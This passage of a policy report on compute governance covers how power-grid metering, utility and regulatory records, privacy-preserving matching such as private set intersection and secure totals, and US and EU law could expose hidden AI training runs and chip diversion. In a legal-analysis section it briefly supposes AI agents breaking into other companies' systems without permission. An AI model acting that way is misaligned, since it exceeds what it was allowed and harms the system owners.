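The utility may have a single meter for a data centre with twenty tenants, and only the landlord's meters can separate their loads. Fluctuations in those loads also partly cancel out. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) models training and inference on shared chips, using job records from MIT and Microsoft, and finds that the mixture is smoother overall, though short, steep changes remain. Mixing may hide training less well than it seems to, because the simulated detector still worked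 when the main training run supplied only a fifth of the AI load, although it can't identify which tenant is training.

Much of this smoothing is unrelated to deception. Grid operators want data centres to reduce large, regular swings in power use because they strain the grid. As more sites comply, the power signal that researchers hope to use will probably fade at both honest and dishonest sites.

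### The Virginia disconnections

Grid operators worry even more that a large load might suddenly disconnect. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. The event is covered in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, which caused six voltage drops in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds.

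The protection on the line worked as intended, and the data centres disconnected themselves without any utility cutting them off. Many had controls that counted voltage disturbances and switched the site to backup power after three within a minute. At the third drop, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at once and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

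Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When demand suddenly disappears, they supply more power than customers are using, so they speed up and the frequency of the whole grid rises. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. Either increase can damage equipment or cause more customers to disconnect. In this case frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it.

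A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, also in Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, reports that a first group of data centres stopped drawing 2,970 MW from the grid. This disturbed the voltage enough to make a second group stop drawing 1,099 MW. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, and bringing supply and demand back within limits took nine minutes.

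A 45 MW cluster is only 3 per cent of the load lost in 2024, and the grid could easily absorb its loss. The grid could not so easily absorb the loss of a campus of a gigawatt or more, which is one reason why cutting the power to enforce a compute rule would be dangerous without the grid operator's help. The 2024 review also shows how little the utilities knew about these customers, because NERC had to ask the data centres' owners why the sites had disconnected.

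### Rules for large loads

The rules that followed are meant to fill that gap. NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and published its first white paper on their risks in July 2025. A survey of utilities and grid operators that September found that their models could not predict how 77 per cent of the data-centre load under review (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

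In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Its actions include deciding what technical data to demand from new data centres and studying the grid's stability around them at least once a year. The actions are not mandatory, but recipients had to answer 33 questions about them (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026).

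Binding rules are now close. On 16 July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (FERC, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). NERC must also propose criteria for registering data centres themselves (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). Until now NERC has dealt with utilities and generators and had no direct authority over these customers. The draft standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026), and in November NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM does not expect national rules on staying connected through a voltage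 drop until 2027.

The draft standards would cover computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The 45 MW cluster falls just below this threshold. An earlier registration proposal would have started at 20 MW and 60 kilovolts, and might well have covered the cluster (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers*). Neither threshold would cover four separate 11 MW sites.

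Texas's Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, generally applies to new loads of 75 MW or more. Applicants must disclose any similar requests elsewhere in the state and describe their backup generators. In an emergency, the state's grid operator can tell these sites to cut their consumption or switch to their own generators. Sites connected after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when it has to cut off customers to protect the grid. *Unpacking Texas' New Grid Reliability Rules For Data Centers* (Bell, 2026) reports that the operator is also introducing mandatory rules on staying connected through disturbances.

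Federal regulators are also pursuing flexibility. In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to improve how they connect large loads, with replies due by 17 August, according to Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* (2026). FERC wants them to offer new services for customers with flexible demand and to accommodate generation on the customer's side of the meter. Such generation could leave utilities with less evidence, because less of the customer's power would pass through their meters.

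All of these rules exist to keep the grid reliable, so NERC could not use them to ask a data centre what it is training. A utility that passed on a customer's file for some other purpose might breach its contract or a state privacy rule. Planning applications and regulatory filings, however, often make a site's location and approximate size public. Customers can also consent to share more. BIS, for instance, could ask an applicant for an export licence to let its utility confirm the contracted capacity and monthly consumption of the site where the chips will go. BIS could then check the applicant's account against those two figures without seeing the fast measurements, which reveal more about its business. Without consent, an agency would need a legal order or a new law to obtain information that is not public.

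### The miners' survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, tried to get similar information directly from the operators of computing sites. It estimated that cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to earn digital coins, used between 0.6 and 2.3 per cent of US electricity. The wide range shows how little it could tell from utility data. In January 2024 it announced a compulsory survey of 82 miners about their sites' locations, electricity use and equipment.

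US law normally requires an agency to publish a planned survey and invite comments, first for 60 days and then for another 30. EIA skipped this by getting emergency approval from the White House budget office, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could together strain the grid. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in federal court in Texas on 22 February. The judge halted the survey the next day, finding that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing there was no real emergency. A week later EIA agreed to abandon the survey, destroy the answers it had received and start again with public comment.

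The deciding issue in the case was EIA's haste. The court did not rule that miners could keep their electricity use secret, and EIA kept its general power to demand energy data. An agency that may need figures from data centres urgently should therefore get its questions approved in advance.

EIA has since approached data centres more cautiously, starting in 2026 with pilot surveys in a few regions, including Texas and northern Virginia. Other agencies' ability to use the answers from a full survey would depend on what EIA promised companies when it collected them. EIA conducts some surveys under a law that allows only statistical use, which would rule out passing a company's answers to an export-control investigator. For other surveys, it must give company data to federal agencies that request it for official use. Companies would be less forthcoming if their answers could be shared this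 way, so a survey designed to catch violators might catch few of them and also produce worse statistics.

### The Sacramento case

For about a decade, Sacramento's public utility searched its household electricity records by postcode and gave police the addresses of customers who used a lot, rather than only answering questions about a suspect. The police were looking for illegal cannabis farms, which need strong lamps. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips. Sheriff's deputies accused one man of growing cannabis when he was running medical equipment and an electric wheelchair.

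Residents and a community group sued in 2022 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In November 2025 a state court ruled that the programme broke a California law protecting customers' meter data. The law makes an exception for ongoing investigations, but the court held that this did not cover regular requests for the records of everyone in an area in the hope of finding a crime.

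A data centre has weaker privacy claims than a household, and the California ruling does not bind other states, but the same distinction is sensible for compute governance. A request about one address, made after a chip vendor reports that its machines there have stopped sending telemetry, resembles an investigation, whereas a standing order for a list of every customer above 10 MW resembles the Sacramento programme. Most customers on that list would be factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres.

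## Combining records without pooling them all

Asking about one address reveals less than sharing a list of every large customer, but it only works if the vendor and the utility can tell that they mean the same site. Often they can't, because each company organizes its records to suit its own business. Most of the difficulty in combining records is in matching them, and even good cryptography does little to help with that.

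### Matching the records

A hypothetical firm, Harbour Nine, runs one cluster in Malaysia and rents more capacity elsewhere. The server maker has a delivery address for it, with a freight agent as the recipient. The cloud operator has an account in the name of Harbour Nine's Singaporean parent. The network operator has a network number registered to a Malaysian subsidiary, and the utility has a meter in the landlord's name, so no single entry appears in all four files.

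The server maker, the network operator and the utility all have records that identify a place, so they can match them by map coordinates, which are more reliable than written addresses. The cloud operator's records identify a legal person, and linking that person to a place requires the lease or the landlord's list of tenants. Companies are best matched by their number in an official register, since names vary in spelling and translation.

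Banks also have trouble matching each other's records. France avoids this with a register, launched in May 2026, in which banks flag suspicious accounts by account number, without names, according to *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Every bank writes an account number the same way. The nearest equivalent in compute governance is a chip's serial number, but utilities and network operators never see it. Searches by name are more error-prone. When the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, invited comments on its own search scheme in 2025, six of the eight organisations that replied asked for more identifiers to reduce false matches, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial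 Institutions*.

Front companies defeat a match on registration numbers because each company has its own number. In the earlier example of a developer who rents from four operators under four names, the operators would find no customer in common. They would find one if each had traced its customer's ultimate owner and matched on the owner's number instead. That match fails too if the owner uses a different nominee for each company. Investigators could then look for a shared director, bank account or login address, but these are weaker evidence. A company formation agent may give thousands of honest firms the same address and director.

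Resellers cause both false matches and missed matches. Two operators that supply the same reseller will find a match even if the machines serve unrelated users, while a user who rents through two resellers will not match. Only the resellers' own customer lists can correct these errors.

### What a second sign adds

Once companies have matched their records, a second company's evidence can greatly strengthen a weak suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 customers are breaking a rule. One company checks for a sign, such as heavy use by a tiny firm, that flags 90 per cent of the violators and 5 per cent of the honest customers. Two other companies each check for a different sign with the same error rates, and the errors are all independent.

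| Signs that must agree | Violators flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | About 500 | Under 2% |
| Two | About 8 | About 25 | 24% |
| Three | About 7 | About 1 | 85% |

Each sign is 18 times as likely to flag a violator as an honest customer (90 ÷ 5), so each sign that flags a customer multiplies the odds of a violation by 18. The odds start at 10 to 9,990, or about 0.001, and rise to 0.018 with one sign, 0.32 with two and 5.8 with three. Requiring all three signs misses about three violators, compared with one when a single sign is enough.

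The multiplication fails if the signs share a source. Suppose the cloud operator and the network operator both look up customers in the same commercial database, which wrongly lists some honest firms as shell companies. If the second sign simply repeats the first, the operators still have 9 true flags and 500 false ones, and the agreement between the signs adds no information. If it repeats half of the first sign's false flags, about 250 false flags remain, and 3 per cent of all flags are correct instead of 24.

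Signs can also share a cause. Chip-hours, network traffic and electricity use all rise with a customer's size, so an honest start-up that has grown tenfold in a year may set off all three alarms. In the Super Micro case, storage would explain both the missing updates and the unused power, so an undeclared change of owner would add more to either sign than the other sign does.

Human judgement also makes signs less independent, because a company that hears of another's suspicion may judge the customer more harshly. According to FATF, 65 per cent of the investigations that began with shared intelligence in a sample of six British financial institutions led the recipient to take action against a risk. That is encouraging, but the recipients already knew of the suspicion, which may have influenced some of their decisions. Under an arrangement for compute, each company could record its own judgement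 before it sees anyone else's.

The best numbers on combined records come from artificial data. Project Aurora, run by the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks, unrelated to the export-control agency BIS), tested machine-learning models in a first phase that ended in 2023. The data covered more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The project detected three times as much money laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80 per cent, according to the bank's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers planted the laundering patterns themselves, so real criminals could be harder to find. In July 2025 the bank's project page listed real-world trials among the aims of a new phase.

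### Asking only after a flag

The simplest way to limit sharing is for a company to send nothing until it has a reason for suspicion, and then ask a narrow question. In the invented example, the first company would ask the second about its 509 flagged customers and keep the other 9,491 names to itself. The second would confirm about 33, and the third would be told about only those. The final list would be the same as with full pooling, because either method lists only customers flagged by all three signs.

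One company can ask another for a single fact instead of its full records. For example, if thousands of servers never request updates, Nvidia could ask the local utility whether the declared address draws more than 1 MW. The utility would answer yes or no without having to hand over a bill.

US banks have answered questions of this kind since 2002 under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. An investigator must first certify that there is credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. Every two weeks, FinCEN posts suspects' names and other identifiers on a secure site, and the banks search their records and reply only if they find a match. A match is only a lead, so the investigator still needs a subpoena or other legal process to obtain documents. By September 2025 the programme had handled 8,125 requests, according to FinCEN (2025).

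The programme is expensive because each question goes to almost every institution. FinCEN estimates that 12,726 institutions each search for about 580 names a year, costing $67 million in total, or about $116,000 per name. This estimate assumes four minutes per search, but FinCEN's 2022 estimate assumed 32, so the true cost could be much higher. Far fewer cloud operators rent out large clusters, and a question about one site needs to go only to the utility that supplies it.

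Every company that receives a question learns who is under suspicion, even if it has no relevant data. An intermediary can reduce this exposure by passing each question only to companies that do. In Germany, a trustee owned by the state of Hesse has carried questions between banks through the safeAML system since April 2025. FATF reports that the trustee cannot see the transaction data itself and that only three banks have joined so far.

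The rule's main weakness is that it depends on somebody raising the first flag. A developer who divides a training run among four operators may look ordinary to each of them, so none of them raises one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting such splitting as an unsolved problem.

### Reports at a threshold

A rule can instead require a report whenever a measurement passes a set level, whether or not anyone is suspicious. For a cloud operator, the measurement might be a customer's total chip-hours in a year.

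Singapore's COSMIC, a platform that six large banks and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) developed together, lets a bank share customer information only if the customer's profile or behaviour meets set conditions (MAS, 2024). The original proposal had two thresholds. Warning signs above the lower one allowed a bank to question another bank, and signs above the higher one obliged it to volunteer what it knew. The recipient then had to assess its own customer, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information*. Linklaters' *MAS consults on FI-FI Information-Sharing Platform for AML/CFT* notes that a bank also had to ask the customer for an explanation, because the signs might be innocent.

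Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that in August 2026 MAS announced plans to add more banks to the network and cover more kinds of crime within two years. Banks had already closed a significant number of suspicious accounts. Account closures are an ambiguous measure of success because an overcautious bank can also drop an honest customer, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS is trying to balance wider sharing against that risk.

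A threshold report reveals the customer's name and rough size, and the lack of a report reveals that a customer is below the threshold. If the threshold is public, an evader can stay just under it. MAS planned to give its thresholds to the banks in a private directive, according to The Paypers' *MAS to launch an information sharing platform for banks in Singapore*. A compute regulator could do the same for reports between companies, but it would have to publish any limit that customers must obey.

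### Why hashing names is weak protection

Companies that want to compare customer lists privately often start by hashing the names, which turns each one into a random-looking string of characters. The same name always produces the same string, so two operators could exchange strings and look for matches.

Anyone with a list of likely names can undo this hashing by hashing every name on the list and looking for matches. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), a blog post by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warns companies against relying on the method. According to the FTC staff, a computer can recover a hashed Social Security number in seconds because there are so few possible numbers. There are even fewer companies, and a national register might contain five million, which an ordinary laptop can hash in a few seconds.

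Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses, but both operators need the key, so either can still test guesses against the other's list. Hashing also makes matching less reliable, because "Harbour Nine Ltd" and "Harbour Nine Limited" produce unrelated strings. Hashing can still be useful as an extra precaution inside a controlled system. Global Relay describes a MAS project on scams that hashes bank account numbers and keeps the data in a secure environment with its own rules on use.

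### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. One version relies on the fact that the order of two powers does not matter: (5²)³ and (5³)² are both 15,625. Two cloud operators, A and B, could use it to look for a shared customer as follows:

1. They agree to list each large customer by its ultimate owner's registration number, written in the same format.
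2. Each operator hashes its entries into large numbers and chooses a secret power.
3. A raises its numbers to its secret power and sends them to B. B cannot work backwards, because the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime number, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse that.
4. B raises A's numbers to B's own secret power and returns them in the same order. It also sends its own list, shuffled and raised to B's power only.
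5. A raises B's list to A's power. Every number has now been through both powers, so a shared customer produces the same number on both lists, and A can tell from the order which customer it is.

A can no longer discover names on B's list by guessing from a register, because testing a name requires B's secret power. A can test only the names it submitted in step 3.

The computation takes little time or data transfer. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (Verslype, Kerschbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system built with a government body that links citizens' records. With three data holders and about a million records each, it took 10 seconds on a fast local network and 14 on a slower simulated one, and the data holders exchanged roughly half a gigabyte in total. A cloud operator's list of very large customers would be far shorter than a million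 records.

In this system only a separate collector receives the result, which contains the attached data with substitute identifiers in place of the real ones. That would suit a clearinghouse. A data holder can also keep its data locked unless the overlap reaches a minimum size, typically about 1,000 records. This minimum protects individuals in medical research, but it would block a search for one hidden developer.

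The system finds only entries that appear on every list, so it would miss a developer who used four operators out of twenty. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) solves this problem for computer security. Canadian universities and research institutions already send their network logs, in readable form, to a central body, CANARIE, which looks for outside addresses that contact several institutions within a short period. In the proposed method, each institution turns each address into a fragment of a secret, and CANARIE can recover the secret only if at least three institutions hold the same address.

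On a week of real logs from 54 institutions, a server with 80 processor cores took 170 seconds on average, and 438 at worst, to match an hour's data. An earlier method would have taken days. If cloud operators used a threshold of three, they would expose the developer with four rentals, but also every honest firm that uses three clouds.

Approximate matching could match misspelt names, but it needs much more computation. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) reports large gains in speed and tests on about 65,000 entries per side, which is enough for a list of large customers. But its method measures the distance between sets of numbers, so someone would first have to convert company names into numbers that are close together when the names are similar.

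All these methods still leak some information. The operators usually learn the length of each other's lists, and whoever receives the result learns about every shared customer, most of whom are innocent. Some versions reveal only how many entries match, but *AnonPSI* (2023) shows how repeated runs can identify the matching entries. An attacker can submit half of a list, see whether the count falls to zero, and repeat with the half that contains the match, which finds one match among 1,000 names in about ten runs. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding dummy entries to hide the true count. Limiting the number of runs would also help.

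Cryptography also cannot ensure that operators submit honest lists. An operator could add a rival's suspected customers to see whether they match, or leave out its own most valuable customer. An auditor would have to compare each list with the operator's billing records.

Financial firms have begun to test such tools. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, says banks in its trials could check suspicious accounts across borders in real time without exposing customer data, according to RegTech Africa's *Swift, Global Banks Trial AI and Data-Sharing Tools to Combat Financial Fraud*. Cloud operators do not appear to be running anything comparable, although Heim and colleagues called in 2024 for a way for them to exchange such information privately. They noted that details of training runs are commercially sensitive and that sharing them might raise antitrust problems.

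### Secure totals

Operators that find a shared customer still don't know how much compute it used in total. The four operators in the split rental each billed about 17 million chip-hours, and they can add these figures without disclosing them to one another.

The first operator splits its 17 into four random pieces that add up to it, for example 40, −65, 12 and 30. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, who do the same with their own figures. Each operator then adds the four pieces it holds and announces only the result. The announced results add up to 68 million chip-hours, because they include every piece exactly once. This is almost exactly what a run of 10²⁶ operations needs, so the total would justify asking questions that no single bill justified. Real systems use remainders here too, so that nobody can infer anything about the size of the original figure from a single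 piece.

The arithmetic takes almost no computation, but the total can reveal individual operators' figures. If only two operators take part, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Three of the four operators could combine their figures to work out the fourth's. If the group publishes one total before a new operator joins and another just after, the difference may reveal the newcomer's figure. A more complex calculation could disclose only whether the total is above the threshold, which is all a regulator needs at first.

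Secure totals also depend on the earlier match, because the operators must know which accounts to add together. If the developer's nominees have hidden the common owner, the operators will get a separate total of 17 million for each account.

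## Establishing what the law lets companies share

Cloud operators need a legal basis to compare their customers, even if their method reveals only matches. US law provides one for sharing evidence of a cyberattack. No equivalent law covers evidence of smuggled chips, front companies or undeclared training runs, so what a company may share depends on the kind of record and who receives it.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

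The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows a company to monitor its own systems and share certain information about threats "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). The Act creates no duty to share information, or to warn anyone or act after receiving it (FindLaw, *Protection from liability*, 2024).

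The Act covers defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks an attack, and cyber threat indicators. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the following:

- probing of a system for weaknesses
- a weakness, or a way to exploit one or get past a security control
- a way to trick a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
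- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the harm from an incident, including what data the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. A company may share an indicator only for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its data from such a threat or a security weakness.

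A company that meets these conditions has strong protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators. The U.S. Code also lets private companies exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, and it requires recipients to follow any lawful restrictions the sender sets. According to Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion About Authorities*, the government can't release the information in response to a freedom of information request, and the sender keeps its trade-secret protection. The U.S. Code counts a city-owned electricity supplier as a private entity but not a foreign power, which could exclude some state-owned utilities abroad.

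To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends an indicator to the government electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's reporting system. That system passes indicators to six other departments and offices, including the Commerce Department, which BIS belongs to. Federal agencies may use them only for certain purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting computer fraud, espionage or trade-secret theft. Export-control offences are not among the permitted purposes, so BIS could not normally use an indicator to prosecute a smuggler.

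Before sharing, a company must also remove anything it knows is personal information, unless that information relates directly to the threat. If someone hijacks an engineer's cloud account, the account name probably relates directly to the attack, but the engineer's home address does not.

### Which of the five threats the Act covers

No court appears to have applied the definition to compute governance. The table below is therefore an interpretation, not settled law.

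| Threat | Probably an indicator | Probably not an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | A method of extracting a chip's private key | A suspicious order, or a chip that fails to answer a location check |
| Forbidden remote access through a front company | A stolen login that the customer uses to hide | The customer's true owner, or how much compute it rents |
| Undeclared large training run | A way to tamper with the operator's usage records | The size of the run |
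| Theft of model weights or hijacking of compute | A stolen credential, or the address that received the data | The victim's ordinary usage |
| AI agents acting without permission | The addresses that sent the attack, and the flaw it exploited | The name of the agent's owner, unless someone needs it to stop the attack |

Diversion mostly falls outside the Act because a smuggler who drives chips across a border does nothing on or through an information system. That reasoning doesn't apply to the extracted key, which defeats a control that protects the chip's firmware and identity.

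The front company is the hardest case. The definition of an attacker's remote control includes any method for "unauthorized" remote access to a system or use of it. A firm that export rules bar from renting accelerators is arguably an unauthorised user, especially if it lied to open the account. But this argument probably fails because the front company pays its bills and leaves the machines unharmed, so an operator that reports it does so to enforce export controls, not to protect a system. Congress also excluded actions that only break a consumer's terms of service from the definition of a cybersecurity threat. A contract for thousands of accelerators is not a consumer agreement, but breaking it is still a cybersecurity threat only if it endangers a system or data.

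An AI agent that breaks into another company's system should count as a threat under the Act even if nobody told it to break in, because the definition depends on the action and its possible effect and does not require a human attacker. The Act is therefore more useful against such agents, the newest of the five threats, than against smuggling, which has led to the most prosecutions.

### Whether the Act is in force

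The Act is in force as of 4 December 2026 but expires on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. After a lapse, Congress revived it through 30 January 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. That extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

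Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September as part of a stopgap funding law, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs Bill to avert government shutdown before mid-term elections* (2026). The relevant clause, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changes only the expiry date.

A longer renewal is possible within days. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. The bill would also define artificial intelligence, but MeriTalk mentions no new permission to share evidence of smuggling or training runs. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a funding bill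 that may include the defence bill. Senator Rand Paul has long held up a lasting renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

If the Act lapses on 11 December, it will still protect what companies shared while it was in force. Reports shared after that date would lack protection unless Congress again renewed the Act retroactively, which no company could count on when deciding whether to share. Industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse would fundamentally endanger Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for software flaws. A compute-governance arrangement that relied on the Act would face the same risk.

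Reporting serious cyberattacks may become compulsory under a separate 2022 law, but the rule that would put it into effect was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Critical infrastructure companies covered by the rule would generally have 72 hours to report a substantial incident. Chip smuggling is not a cyber incident, so any duty to report it would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Chip Security Act.

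### Private meetings with officials

Companies that collectively advise a federal agency are also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires such groups to announce their meetings, hold them in public and release their papers. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council and used a power in the Homeland Security Act to exempt it from these rules. Companies could then discuss weaknesses in power grids or telephone networks with officials in private. The exemption did not protect them from antitrust law.

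The department ended the council in March 2025. Its successor, the ANCHOR-CI framework of councils, has an initial term of two years. Two years is also the default term for committees set up under the Homeland Security Act power that the department used for the old council, so it may well have used that power again. But committees set up under that power are not automatically exempt from the open-meeting rules, so a company should check that the framework's charter or founding notice contains an explicit exemption before its staff discuss anything confidential there.

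These rules generally do not apply when officials only collect facts or ask companies for their individual views, so a utility could answer a question from BIS about one site without any council. Private meetings matter more while companies are designing an arrangement, for example if all four industries want to advise the government jointly on how much unexplained computing should trigger a report.

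### Rivals and antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A chip vendor and a power utility do not compete, so one asking the other about a single address carries little antitrust risk. Cloud operators compete with one another, and some also compete with chip vendors. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators and rents out Nvidia's.

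When rivals exchange information without agreeing on prices, courts usually judge the exchange by its likely effect on competition. They consider how many companies are in the market and how recent and specific the data is. Few companies rent out clusters of 8,000 accelerators, and one that knew another's current customers, prices or spare capacity could use this to raise its own prices or avoid competing for a contract.

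The 2015 Act would not protect such an exchange. Its antitrust exemption does not permit companies to fix prices, organise a boycott, or exchange prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, partly because such information is usually technical. That reasoning supports sharing an attacker's network address, but it gives little support for sharing how many chip-hours a customer uses.

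Private set intersection and secure totals help here because each operator learns less about its rivals' business. An independent body could reduce the risk further by receiving the result and telling the operators only that a customer needs checking. Each operator should then decide alone whether to keep the customer. If several agree to turn the customer away, it could sue them for a boycott, and it would have an especially strong case if the match was wrong.

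### Communications records

US communications law puts tighter limits on sharing customer records with the government than with competitors. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a company that offers storage or processing to the public may not voluntarily give customer records to a federal, state or local agency unless an exception applies. It may give the same records to anyone else, as long as they do not include the contents of communications. Under this law alone, a cloud operator could give a competitor the name of a customer renting 8,000 accelerators, but could not volunteer that name to BIS without an exception.

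The exceptions include the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and disclosure necessary to protect the operator's own rights or property. The last two do not apply to a customer merely because it is a front company, if it pays on time. BIS can subpoena basic records, such as the customer's name, address, session times and source of payment. More detailed usage records generally require a court order, and files usually require a warrant.

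The restriction applies to companies that provide the service, so a chip vendor can tell BIS who bought its hardware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is less certain because it processes customers' measurements online, and a court might decide that the locations it stores are customer records. Nvidia can avoid the question by making consent a condition of use, and its plan to require location information for government audits could serve that purpose.

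Other laws restrict how network operators collect data. The Wiretap Act covers the contents of communications and the Pen Trap Statute covers routing information, as Wiley Rein explains in its Mondaq article. Both have exceptions that let an operator collect data to run and protect its own network. An operator that already keeps flow records for that purpose has a better legal position than one that starts collecting them only to look for hidden training runs.

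Leased fibre may come under another rule, which requires US telecommunications carriers to keep the destination, location and amount of a customer's use confidential. The rule has an exception that lets carriers protect themselves and others from fraudulent or unlawful use of the service. A carrier could probably rely on this exception if a customer used a line to attack someone. It is much less clear that the exception covers a training run spread across two data centres, because no federal law generally prohibits one.

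### European rules

In the EU, Article 29 of the NIS2 directive requires member states to let companies in important industries exchange cybersecurity information voluntarily. These companies include cloud operators, data centres, internet exchanges and electricity companies. They may share details of attackers, weaknesses and methods if this helps to prevent, detect or recover from incidents, or otherwise improves cybersecurity. They must tell the national authority when they join such an arrangement.

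NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services that a system provides. Much like the US Act, this covers the theft of model weights but not a smuggled chip or a large training run. NIS2 gives companies less protection than the US Act, because it contains no general immunity from lawsuits and does not suspend competition law. Each country implements the directive through its own laws, so details vary.

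The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately restricts sharing data about people, but not about companies. Harbour Nine's registration number is not personal data, but its director's name is, and so may be the network address from which an employee logs in. To share personal data, a company needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the person. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but enforcing another country's export controls is a weaker argument. A subpoena from BIS would not by itself justify sending personal data from Frankfurt to Washington, because the GDPR sets separate conditions for transfers outside the EU.

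### Utility customers and the grid

No single US law governs the confidentiality of electricity customers' data. Under state rules and its own terms, a utility usually can't disclose an individual customer's consumption without consent or a legal demand. The Sacramento ruling shows that a court may read an exception for police investigations narrowly.

Utilities can often publish total electricity use for groups of customers, but this does not work well for data centres. Some states have used a 15/15 rule, under which a group must contain at least 15 customers and none may account for more than 15 per cent of the total. A group that includes a 45 MW cluster fails this test if it draws less than 300 MW in total.

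Federal law separately protects critical electric infrastructure information, which is mainly engineering detail that would help someone plan an attack on the grid. Once FERC or the Energy Department designates information as such, it is exempt from freedom of information requests. A detailed diagram of the substation that serves a data centre would probably qualify, so an investigator should ask for monthly meter readings instead. Those probably would not qualify, although the customer's right to confidentiality would still apply.

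### Contract terms

Even when all these laws permit a disclosure, a contract may forbid it. The 2015 Act leaves contract and trade secret rights intact, and it doesn't let the government compel anyone to share. The Act also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing, and it is unclear how that requirement fits with the preserved contract rights. A company that has promised confidentiality would therefore be unwise to rely on the Act to excuse a breach.

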